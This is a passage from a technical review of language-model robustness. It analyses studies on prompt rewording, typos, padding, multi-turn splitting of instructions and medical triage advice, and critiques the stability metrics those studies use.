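where a is the answer before, b is the answer after, and the sum covers every combination of yes and no. The measure is low for anyone who nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose a model recommends managing at home for 2 patients in 100 and changes none of its answers. Its mutual information is 0.14 bits. A student who recommends it for 40 in 100 and then changes 20 answers, ten in each direction, gets 0.26 bits and so appears more consistent.

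The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or referrals. Because their answers were so one-sided, the measure may have made the models look less stable than the students.

The students recommended managing at home over 30% more often for cases that GPT-4 had turned into a conversation and then a summary than for the original cases. The models' average advice hardly changed. The team suggests that the rewriting may have hidden or played down symptoms. If so, the students were right to change their advice, and the models should have changed theirs too.

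### When a different answer is justified

The altered messages also may not keep their original meaning. The team told a model to add words such as "possibly" and "sort of" to make a patient sound unsure, and words such as "really" and "very" to make the language colourful. A doctor could reasonably treat "possibly chest pain" differently from "chest pain", and "very tired" differently from "tired", so some of the changed advice may be sensible.

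Stronger words should, if anything, suggest worse symptoms and a greater need for care. But with colourful language, about half of the extra changes in advice about managing at home (6.5 of 12.9 points) were towards less care, which is hard to defend. Extra spaces and lower-case letters carry no information about symptoms, so the 6 points of change they caused look like instability.

Gender is less clear. The team excluded conditions such as ovarian cancer, but sex can also affect the risk of conditions that both men and women get. In one of their examples, a 55-year-old woman asks when heart flutters would call for medicine to prevent strokes. Doctors have long used a stroke-risk score that counts being female as a risk factor, so a different answer for a man could be medically justified.

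A better test separates what the evidence shows from what the patient should do. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment with positive or negative wording. For example, the patient might say that a doctor expects the treatment to work, or to fail. Another model then judged whether each reply described the evidence as for or against the treatment.

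When the team repeated the same positively framed question, the two replies agreed 76.2% of the time. When one question was framed positively and the other negatively, agreement fell to 72.0%. The framing effect was statistically clear but small compared with the disagreement between replies to identical questions. A doctor's doubts are no reason to describe the results of the same trials differently, though they might justify different advice for a particular patient, since the doctor may know something the trials don't cover.

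### What an error costs

Benchmarks usually count every wrong answer equally. In the MIT experiment with patient messages, overall agreement with the clinicians did not change, even though the models wrongly told more patients to manage at home. Other answers must have improved enough to balance these errors. The improvements don't make up for the errors from the patients' point of view, because an unnecessary appointment wastes time and money, while staying at home with a serious illness can delay treatment. Patients also have no easy way to check the advice, whereas programmers can run the code a model gives them.

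The errors may also affect some people more than others. Typos and extra spaces were meant to imitate messages from patients with limited English or little experience with computers. With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. MIT News reports that the altered messages led the models to wrongly advise a higher percentage of women against seeking care. These experiments measured the models' advice, not what happened to patients.

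### Requests given piece by piece

Users also differ in how much they say at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into short pieces and revealed them over several turns. The tasks included programming, database queries, school maths and summaries.

In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first message of the split version contains only the question of how long it will be before he is ready, and later messages supply the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before the message about melting will probably give three hours. The correct answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 an hour.

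GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The task and scoring method were the same as for the complete instruction. Laban and colleagues explain in the version published in 2026 that a model could attempt an answer at every turn and received credit for its best one, which should have favoured the split conversations.

Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, so the team ran a control that put all the pieces into one message as a list. Scores on the list averaged 95% of those on the original instructions. In the split conversations, the 15 models scored 39% lower on average than with the original instructions. GPT-4o's average over the six tasks fell from 73 to 45 out of 100. Scores for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, dropped about as much as those for the others.

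On four of the tasks, the team also tried repeating the information:

| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then a full recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Every turn repeats all earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Although the recap gave GPT-4o all the information in a single message, the model scored 14 points lower than when it saw the same list in a new conversation. Something in the earlier exchange must have lowered its score. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own mistaken answers.

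### Lower ability or lower reliability

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and divided the loss in performance into two parts. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly the best a model can do on that instruction, and unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between good and bad runs. In the split conversations, aptitude fell by about 15%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to around 50 points. They conclude that the models mostly kept their ability but became much less reliable.

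The two percentages are not shares of the 39% loss. The measures are also crude for tasks with only right and wrong answers. With ten runs scored 0 or 100, at least two successes give an aptitude of 100, and at least two failures bring the 10th percentile down to 0. A model that succeeds in eight runs and one that succeeds in two therefore both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Aptitude can stay high even when a model fails most of the time, so a user who asks once may see what looks much more like lost ability than the aptitude score suggests.

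Reducing the randomness of the output to its lowest setting cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 points to 2.8, but when the instructions were split across several messages, it stayed at about 30. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers another explanation, that models can do the task but misjudge what the user intends.

### Newer models

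Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026), the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

In September 2026, a separate team ran the same six tasks on newer models for *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). Splitting the instructions lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o had lost 28 points in the original experiment, so the new set-up was evidently milder, and Luna's loss is best compared with GPT-4o's 19.3 points. The team ran each conversation only once, so they couldn't separate a loss of ability from a loss of reliability.

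They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies caused the problem, by replacing each one with "Acknowledged" and asking for the final answer again. On tasks with right and wrong answers, this corrected the answer in 51% of failed conversations but made it wrong in 15% of successful ones. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, and DeepSeek's fell by 14.9. Results improved for calls to software tools but worsened for programming, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are often worth keeping.

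### Simulated and real users

GPT-4o-mini is an unusual user because it reveals at most one piece of the instruction per turn, never changes its request, and always supplies every detail if the conversation goes on long enough. Laban and colleagues expect losses with real people to be larger. The losses could be smaller if real users give more of the information at the start, or notice a hasty answer and correct it. Giving more at the start may not help much, since in a small test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the team split each instruction into just two parts.

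Two studies compared simulated users directly with people on a different kind of task, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users and found the simulations too cooperative, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English. Simulations may still be adequate for ranking models. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which they ranked assistants much as people did, though only for maths tutoring and writing documents.

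A simulated patient with a complete case record is probably more helpful than a real one. *MTDiag* (2026) points out that real patients misunderstand questions, forget things and struggle to describe symptoms. Even with simulated patients, models do badly when they have to ask for the facts. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), diagnostic accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower in conversation than with a standard written record. The models collected only 10% to 37% of the available information and often stopped asking too soon, so many of their errors came from facts they never obtained. In Laban's experiment, by contrast, the models could eventually see everything they needed.

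*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, but follow-up questions may just be harder. Yun and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues in which models did worse on medical tasks when members of the public used them, and they think vague or incomplete questions were the likely cause.

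## Whether a model that is good at a task is also stable on it

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that instability mainly affects tasks that models do badly. In their view, once a model has mastered a task, it gives the same answer however the prompt presents the question. If they are right, instability matters less. It should decline as models improve, and researchers could spend less effort on measuring it separately.

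### Nine models in 24 settings

The team tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked every question in 24 settings, which combined two wordings of the prompt, two or four worked examples, two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token) and three noise conditions. For the noise conditions, they left the prompt unchanged, replaced every space with another character such as a tab, or added a random string at the beginning and end. A model was consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24 settings. A model's performance was its average accuracy over the same settings.

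On IMDB, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive, all nine models had accuracies of 95% to 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of reviews. On GPQA, average accuracy was 45%, and consistency was the lowest of the six datasets. Across all combinations of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

That figure mostly reflects a comparison of easy datasets with hard ones. In the paper's listed accuracies, about 87% of the variation is between datasets, and only 13% is between models on the same dataset. The result is strong evidence that models are more stable on easy tasks, but much weaker evidence on whether the better of two models on a given task is also the more stable one.

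Two OpenAI models in the study differed much more in stability than in accuracy. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. On MMLU, they differed by six points in accuracy and 40 points in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge these cases but consider the differences between models modest compared with the overall trend.

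Some of the correlation is also built into the measures. If a model gets a question wrong in only one of the 24 settings, its average accuracy falls and the question no longer counts as consistent. The same overlap affects the results of *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), in which one model, Qwen-plus, answered 11 versions of each of 12,000 instructions. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had a smaller standard deviation across versions (R² = 0.70), which the paper calls a "scaling law". But one very bad answer both lowers the average and raises the standard deviation, and an average near 100 leaves little room for variation.

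### What the random baseline rules out

An accurate model will sometimes give 24 matching answers by luck. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used a random baseline to estimate how often, assuming that a model has the same chance a of being right on every question and that its errors are independent. The chance of 24 right answers is a²⁴. At 95% accuracy this is 0.95²⁴, or 29%, and below 80% accuracy it is almost zero. On IMDB the baseline was between 33% and 54%, far below the observed consistency. On BoolQ the models' consistency exceeded the baseline by an average of 63 points.

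But the baseline is easy to beat. Suppose a model always gets the same 90 out of 100 questions right and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other ten right. Its accuracy is 95% and its consistency is about 90%, three times the baseline, even though its results on the ten hard questions are random. The same happens to some degree whenever some questions are harder than others, because errors are concentrated on the hard ones. Beating the baseline therefore shows only that a model's errors are unevenly spread across questions.

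The comparison is even more lenient on hard datasets, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 24 times counts as consistent, but the baseline calculation counts only right answers.

A better comparison would be 24 runs of a single setting. Both temperatures in the experiment, 0.2 and 0.6, allow some randomness, so some answers would have changed even with an identical prompt. In the team's statistical tests, no single factor, such as the wording or the noise, explained more than about 0.5% of the variation in correctness on any dataset. The experiment can't show whether changes on individual questions cancelled out in the averages or much of the inconsistency was random.

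### Models that fail consistently

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also analysed existing results from ToRR, a benchmark of ten datasets that test reasoning about tables. They found a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness at the dataset level. ToRR's robustness score is one minus the average gap between a model's best and worst scores on the same question.

The paper lists results for 14 models on two of these datasets, and performance and robustness are closely related on only one of them. On WikiTableQuestions, where performance ranged from 0.62 to 0.92, the correlation across models works out at about 0.98. On FinQA, a harder set of questions about financial reports, performance ranged from 0.04 to 0.47 and the correlation is about −0.1.

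Much of the difference comes from one model. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest performance on FinQA, 0.04, and the highest robustness, 0.63. It failed most questions in every version, so its best and worst scores differed little. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.6. Good performance may make a model more stable, but a model can also be stable because it consistently fails, which is why Sadrieh objects to counting consistent failure as robustness.

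### Whether robustness is a separate property

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that robustness "cannot be inferred from mean performance alone". Their main evidence is the brittleness score, the share of the variation in correctness that comes from changes to the prompt. The score was high for large open-weight models as well as small ones.

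The two teams' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Because the brittleness score is a share of a total that shrinks near perfect accuracy, it can rise while the amount of instability falls, as in this made-up example of 100 questions from each of two tasks:

| | Hard task | Nearly mastered task |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 30 | 90 |
| Always wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Right in half of the versions | 40 | 10 |
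| Accuracy | 50% | 95% |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Part due to prompts | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Brittleness score | 40% | 53% |

On the nearly mastered task, only a quarter as many questions are unstable, but the brittleness score is higher. The model would therefore count as more robust on this task by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' measure but more brittle by the Brittlebench score.

Real results partly follow this pattern. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, with no random sampling. The table shows results for eight of the models on GSM8K. The last column gives the share of problems on which the result changed with the wording.

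| Model | Accuracy on original wording (%) | Unstable problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.7 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.1 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.2 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 15.1 |

Accuracy predicts stability very well here, even between models from different companies. The brittleness score would change much less than the number of unstable problems. Qwen3-32B had only a third as many unstable problems as Qwen3-0.6B. If each model got every unstable problem right in half of its versions, which gives the highest possible score, the score would be about 42% for Qwen3-32B and 49% for Qwen3-0.6B. In this case the score falls slightly instead of rising, but it doesn't reflect most of the improvement.

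Some of the remaining instability may come from faulty paraphrases. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked asked the same thing, depending on the dataset. On GSM8K, all 13 models had an average accuracy across the paraphrases that was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than on the original wording. Strong and weak models lost similar amounts, as one would expect if some paraphrases had damaged the problem.

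On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy was a poor guide to stability. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B each answered about 1% of questions correctly, but Llama's result changed on 4% of questions and Qwen's on 47%. Llama nearly always declined to answer. Qwen was so rarely right that most of its changes must have been between declining and giving a wrong answer.

Mastery does not explain all of the Brittlebench results either. ARC is relatively easy for recent models, so it should have had a high brittleness score if mastery were the full explanation, but differences between questions accounted for most of its variation.

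The better evidence that stability is separate from accuracy comes from models with similar accuracy but different stability. In Brittlebench, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B had almost the same original accuracy, but Qwen lost an average of 6.6 points across the four groups of changes, while Claude lost 2.6. Still, across the eight main models, higher original accuracy tended to go with a smaller average loss (rank correlation 0.67).

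In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found even larger contrasts among small models. They tested the models on SST-2, another set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. Three versions of the prompt put the instruction next to the request for an answer. A fourth put the instruction before the review and the request after it.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Usual position (%) | Instruction moved (%) |
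|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 84.2 | 62.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 92.1 | 86.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.0 | 92.3 | 48.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 88.4 | 43.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.6 | 89.7 | 83.2 |

Phi-4-mini and Gemma-3-4B performed similarly well with the usual prompts, but moving the instruction lowered Phi's accuracy by 6 points and Gemma's by 43. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest, without testing it, that the prompt may then no longer make clear whether to classify a short text or continue it. Mistral's accuracy of 43.4% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two balanced options, so many of its replies may have contained no valid label.

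The advice to treat high performance as a sign of stability is hard to apply in practice. The main study averages performance over 24 settings, so its figures already include losses like Gemma's. Published scores usually leave out such losses because they come from one prompt. To get the more informative average, a developer has to run much of the robustness test that the advice was meant to make less necessary.

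### Closed models and agents

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out closed models because of the cost. They tested only light changes that kept the meaning, and they warn that their conclusions may not apply to strong adversarial attacks (prompts designed to make a model fail) or to models that use software tools.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) partly address this question in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 closed models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks, such as finding information on the web. The other simulates customer service, and the team used only the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors.

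Over 24 months of releases, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. The reliability score combines robustness, consistency between repeated runs, and how well a model predicts its own success. Models differed substantially in their sensitivity to paraphrased instructions, and the newest were generally a little less sensitive. On GAIA, robustness had no systematic relationship with task difficulty, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness comes from mastering a task.

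How stability is measured may explain some of the conflict. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original instructions and cap the result at 1. A model that falls from 90% to 81% gets the same score, 0.9, as one that falls from 30% to 27%. Gains and losses on different tasks also cancel out, so the measure can miss the kind of instability that the 24-setting experiment was designed to find.

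Their measure of consistency between repeated runs has the opposite weakness. For each task it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so a model that fails every time scores a perfect 1. The team found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggested that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also have scored higher partly because they failed some tasks in every run.

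### Size as a predictor

A model's size is a weaker guide to its stability than its performance is. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters on five benchmarks, using 500 questions from each. For each model, they measured the range of its scores across four versions of the prompt. The rank correlation between size and range went from −0.24 on AG News, which involves sorting news stories by topic, to 0.47 on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. A positive correlation means that larger models tended to have wider ranges. None of the five correlations was statistically significant, but with only ten models a correlation would need to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

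The results for one of the ten models, DeepSeek-R1-7B, are also doubtful. It had the widest range on every benchmark, including 91.6 points on SST-2, but replies in these four versions were limited to 32 tokens, which would often cut off a reasoning model like this one before it reached an answer. Without DeepSeek, the correlations still run from about −0.4 to 0.4, so its inclusion doesn't explain the lack of a clear pattern.

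The team left a fifth version, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, out of the range because its scoring was faulty. The scoring program had looked for the answer at the beginning of the reply or of its last line. On ARC-Challenge, five models averaged 14% accuracy under this rule. When the team had each model finish the same reply with a single letter, the average was 81%.

Comparing models from the same family removes some other differences, but studies that do this still disagree about whether larger models are more stable. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, larger Qwen3 models were both more stable and more accurate. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also reports that sensitivity systematically decreases as models in a series get larger. But when Karmakar and Chatterjee tested two sizes each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the larger model had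 the wider range in ten of the 15 comparisons and the narrower range in three. For questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that variation across prompt formats fell from 7.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 2.6 for the 32-billion version, but rose from 3.9 points for a smaller Gemma 3 model to 5.9 for the 27-billion version.

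These results could be consistent if size helps mainly by making a model better at the task. A model that is close to guessing on every prompt has little accuracy to lose, so its range is narrow. Mistral-7B, for example, had a range of just 1.4 points on MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy was below 30%. As a model improves, it starts to succeed on some prompts and fail on others, and the range widens. The range narrows again only when the model succeeds on nearly all of them.

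An older result fits the middle of this path. Sadrieh cites a finding by Cao and colleagues that the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model to 0.156 for the 70-billion one, even though average performance improved. The larger model was still far from mastering the task, scoring 9% with its worst prompts and about 55% with its best. The Qwen3 models on GSM8K are further along. Between 14 and 32 billion parameters, their accuracy stopped rising, and the share of unstable problems barely fell.

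## Whether coping with obfuscation predicts other kinds of robustness

A model that can solve a maths problem written backwards seems likely to cope with typos and odd spacing too. To test this, researchers would have to measure the same models on several kinds of change and check whether the same ones lose the most accuracy each time. They would also have to control for accuracy on the unchanged task. On some benchmarks, more accurate models are also more stable, so a strong model might do well on every kind of change just because the questions are easy for it.

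Coping with obfuscation might predict other kinds of robustness at the level of questions or of models. In the first case, a model that fails on one rewrite of a question would also fail on a different rewrite of it. In the second, a model that copes better than another with encoded text would also cope better with typos. Anyone choosing between models needs to know whether the second holds, but the best evidence so far concerns the first.

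### Questions that fail under many rewrites

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 500 MMLU questions, each rewritten in six ways. Some rewrites rearrange the sentence, as in "It was X that…", and others add distracting material. For each model, the team kept only the questions it answered correctly as originally worded, 399 for Qwen3-32B and 428 for Gemma 4 31B. Qwen then got about 8% of the rewrites wrong, and Gemma about 7%.

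The team tried to predict these failures from three measurements. The first is the margin on the original question,

M = z(correct option) − z(best wrong option),

where z is the raw score that the model gives an answer letter before it converts the scores to probabilities. The second is how far the rewrite moved the model's internal state at one layer, and the third is how much that difference had grown or shrunk at a later layer. A standard regression combined the three into a risk score.

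To test whether the score worked across kinds of rewrite, the researchers fitted it on five kinds and applied it to the sixth, using different questions. When one rewrite failed and another succeeded, the failed one had the higher risk score 95.3% of the time for Qwen and 91.0% for Gemma, compared with 50% by chance. Qwen's figure was between 94.5% and 95.9% for every kind of rewrite. Adding information about the kind of rewrite did not help.

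The margin alone, which doesn't depend on the rewrite, gave 86.9% for Qwen and 78.7% for Gemma. A model that only just prefers the right answer can get the question wrong after almost any change to the prompt. So a model can fail the same questions under different rewrites even if there is no general skill of handling unusual text. Rewrites of the same question share a margin, but the other two measurements still picked out the failed one in 81% of pairs.

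The two models also tended to be fragile on the same questions. Across the 378 questions that both answered correctly, the rank correlation between the models' fragility was 0.44.

The results were less clear on ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions. The risk score ranked 92.6% of pairs correctly for Qwen, but the margin alone ranked 95.6% correctly. Qwen failed on only 15 of 604 rewrites, so the difference may be due to chance. In a later test on 250 other ReClor questions, Hu and colleagues put the answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that made Qwen fail, 28 did so in only one order and none did so in all four. Most of these failures therefore depended on the order of the options as well as the rewording.

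All six kinds of rewrite were in readable English without typos or encodings, and an AI-assisted check rejected three of them for possibly changing the task. The risk score worked about equally well on the accepted and rejected kinds. The study tested only two models, too few to show whether a model that resists one kind of change better than other models also resists another kind better.

### Eight models and four kinds of change

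Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that different perturbations are "largely equivalent", just different ways of adding noise. If so, the models that lose most from one kind of change should also lose most from the others. Their evidence is that none of the changes they tested had much effect on average performance. But two changes can have the same average effect even if they harm different models most. If typos lower model A's score by ten points and model B's by two, and padding lowers A's by two and B's by ten, both changes lower the average score by six points.

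The Brittlebench results allow a rough test of the idea. Romanou and colleagues published the drops for eight models and four groups of changes but did not correlate them. The correlations in the next table are a new calculation from those drops. The last column holds each model's accuracy on the original questions constant, using the formula

r(x, y given a) = [r(x, y) − r(x, a) r(y, a)] / √[(1 − r(x, a)²)(1 − r(y, a)²)],

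where x and y are the drops for two groups of changes and a is the original accuracy. For word-level changes and padding, the correlation is 0.29. Original accuracy has a correlation of −0.33 with the word-level drop and −0.50 with the padding drop, so the adjusted figure is (0.29 − 0.17) / 0.82, or about 0.15.

| Groups compared | Rank correlation | With original accuracy held constant |
|---|---|---|
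| Word-level and padding | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Word-level and augmentation | 0.14 | −0.23 |
| Word-level and paraphrasing | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Padding and augmentation | 0.24 | −0.33 |
| Padding and paraphrasing | −0.48 | −0.42 |
| Augmentation and paraphrasing | −0.45 | −0.46 |

With eight models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero, and slightly more after the adjustment. None of these correlations is that large, so the table neither shows nor rules out a common factor behind the four groups. A study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

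The correlations also depend heavily on which models and benchmarks are included. Leaving out GPT-5 raises the correlation between word-level changes and padding from 0.29 to 0.68. Using only three of the six benchmarks (MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA) changes it to −0.55 for the same eight models. Romanou and colleagues tested three more small models on those benchmarks, and the correlation across all eleven is −0.67, which is statistically significant by the usual test.

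That negative correlation probably comes more from how the drops arise than from a real trade-off. Mistral-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B had the three smallest losses from word-level changes and the three largest from padding. Typos can lower a weak model's score only a little before it reaches the level of guessing, whereas padding can also disrupt the model's answer format and push its score below that level.

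Measurement error also hides any real relationship. The eight word-level drops all lie between 6.5 and 9.4 points, and a different choice of benchmarks could easily reorder them. In general,

measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R₁R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. If both were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4.

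The four groups may not be the right units to compare either. Typos and runs of spaces both count as word-level changes, but the correlation between the score drops they cause is about −0.17. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typos, the least of any model, and 6.5 points to runs of spaces, more than any model except Llama-3.1-8B. All the Brittlebench changes are also mild compared with a cipher or a scrambled grid, so even precise correlations between them would not show whether skill with heavy obfuscation predicts other kinds of robustness.

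### What each test requires

The experiments in earlier sections suggest that a general skill might be hard to find because the tests require different things, and some habits that help on one test hurt on another.

| Test | What success mainly requires | What else can decide the result |
|---|---|---|
| Padding around a question | Ignoring extra characters | Keeping to the required answer format |
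| Typos and missing words | Correcting errors | Having seen the question before |
| Garbled programming problems | Recalling a known problem | Correcting errors where enough text survives |
| Respelled language puzzles | Reasoning from the examples | Recognising the language despite the spelling |
| Scrambled contest maths | Decoding, then reasoning | Refusing, or running out of tokens |
| Proofs and plans with random names | Reasoning from the definitions | Copying each name exactly |

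The clearest conflict involves recall. It helps a model answer a famous programming problem when most of the text is missing, but misleads the model when the prompt looks like a familiar problem and has a different answer. It also helps little with a respelled language puzzle. A model that relied heavily on recall could therefore look very robust in the Cambridge experiment and fragile on LINGOLY-TOO.

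Coping with padding may depend largely on the answer format. In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) made small spacing changes to prompts, such as adding an extra space after "Answer:". Gemma 3 1B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 43% to zero. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%, so the model had evidently stopped giving answers that the scoring program could recognise. When Yao and colleagues listed the permitted answers in the prompt and steered the output towards those tokens, accuracy returned to just over 40%. The model could still answer about as well as before, so better reasoning or a better ability to decipher the prompt would not have fixed the problem.

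A model can also correct errors in a separate step, cleaning up a prompt before answering it. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) found that, on classification tasks, this worked better on average than the other remedies it compared. Where it works, the model must already have been able to do the task. But the step can also damage a prompt. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did this when it rewrote parts of the passages it was supposed to repair.

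Decoding may not be a single skill either. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better on contest problems when the characters were laid out along rows than when they were laid out along columns. Success with one encoding is therefore weak evidence about another, and weaker still about typos, which have no rule for undoing them. Skill at reading encoded text also does not imply that a model's safety training holds on such text. Safeguards can weaken even between ordinary languages, a problem that *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examines.

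Reasoning is the best candidate for a shared factor, because decoding text, solving respelled puzzles and planning with random names all require long, careful work. Reasoning models did better on the respelled puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used more reasoning tokens when a planning task had random names. Written reasoning helped much less with typos in tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4.

Results from separate studies are hard to compare. GPT-5 had the best score on respelled language puzzles but one of the largest losses from typos in Brittlebench. The two skills may be unrelated, but GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in Brittlebench, which could also explain the difference. The studies also have few models in common. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little on either scrambled maths or plans with random names, but one model isn't enough to establish a correlation.

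### Perturbation profiles in small models

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how the same models handled six kinds of damage to 300 Wikipedia passages. The models were four sizes of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and two small Qwen2.5 models. The passages came without questions, so the team measured how the models' predictions changed, not whether their answers were right.

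One measure, output divergence, is the number of edits needed to turn the model's continuation of the damaged text into its continuation of the original, divided by the length of the longer one. The other is the average loss per token,

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens),

where T is the number of tokens. The loss is high when the model finds the text hard to predict. The table shows the smallest GPT-2 with 30% of the text affected. Its loss on undamaged text was 3.9.

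| Change | Output divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.2 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.6 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.4 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.4 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.0 |

The order of severity depends on the measure. Random characters changed the continuation most, but random tokens raised the loss most. The loss appears to include the damaged text itself, and random tokens are unpredictable, so some of that increase would occur in any model.

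The two model families also differed in how much each type of corruption raised their loss. With 30% of the text affected, the GPT-2 models' loss rose 0.86 less than Qwen's for random tokens and 0.52 less for typos, but 0.30 more for shuffled tokens. With only 5% affected, the GPT-2 models' loss rose slightly more than Qwen's for typos. The families split text into different tokens, which makes their losses hard to compare, and Chan and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences. Still, the results don't support ranking one family as more robust overall.

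The smallest GPT-2's internal responses to the six changes overlapped only partly. The model has 144 attention heads, components that control which earlier tokens it draws on. Some, called induction heads, attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current pattern. Heads that did this more strongly tended to spread their attention more widely under all six changes, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. For heads that attend to earlier copies of the same token, the correlation was 0.56 for shuffled tokens but almost zero for typos and random characters.

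Even within one kind of change, coping with random damage did not guarantee coping with deliberate damage. The team replaced tokens in the same positions with either random tokens or tokens chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. At the 30% level, the smallest GPT-2's loss rose to 11.0 with chosen tokens, compared with 8.5 with random ones. Among the four GPT-2 models, the largest had the lowest loss with random tokens, but the second smallest had the lowest with chosen ones.

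All six models are far weaker than those in most of the other experiments, and none had to decode anything or solve a problem. Larger models' robustness might vary less from one kind of change to another, for example if they learned a general way to repair damaged text.

### Training for one kind of robustness

Training is a more direct test than correlation. If training a model to be less sensitive to one kind of change to prompts also makes it less sensitive to other kinds, they must have something in common.

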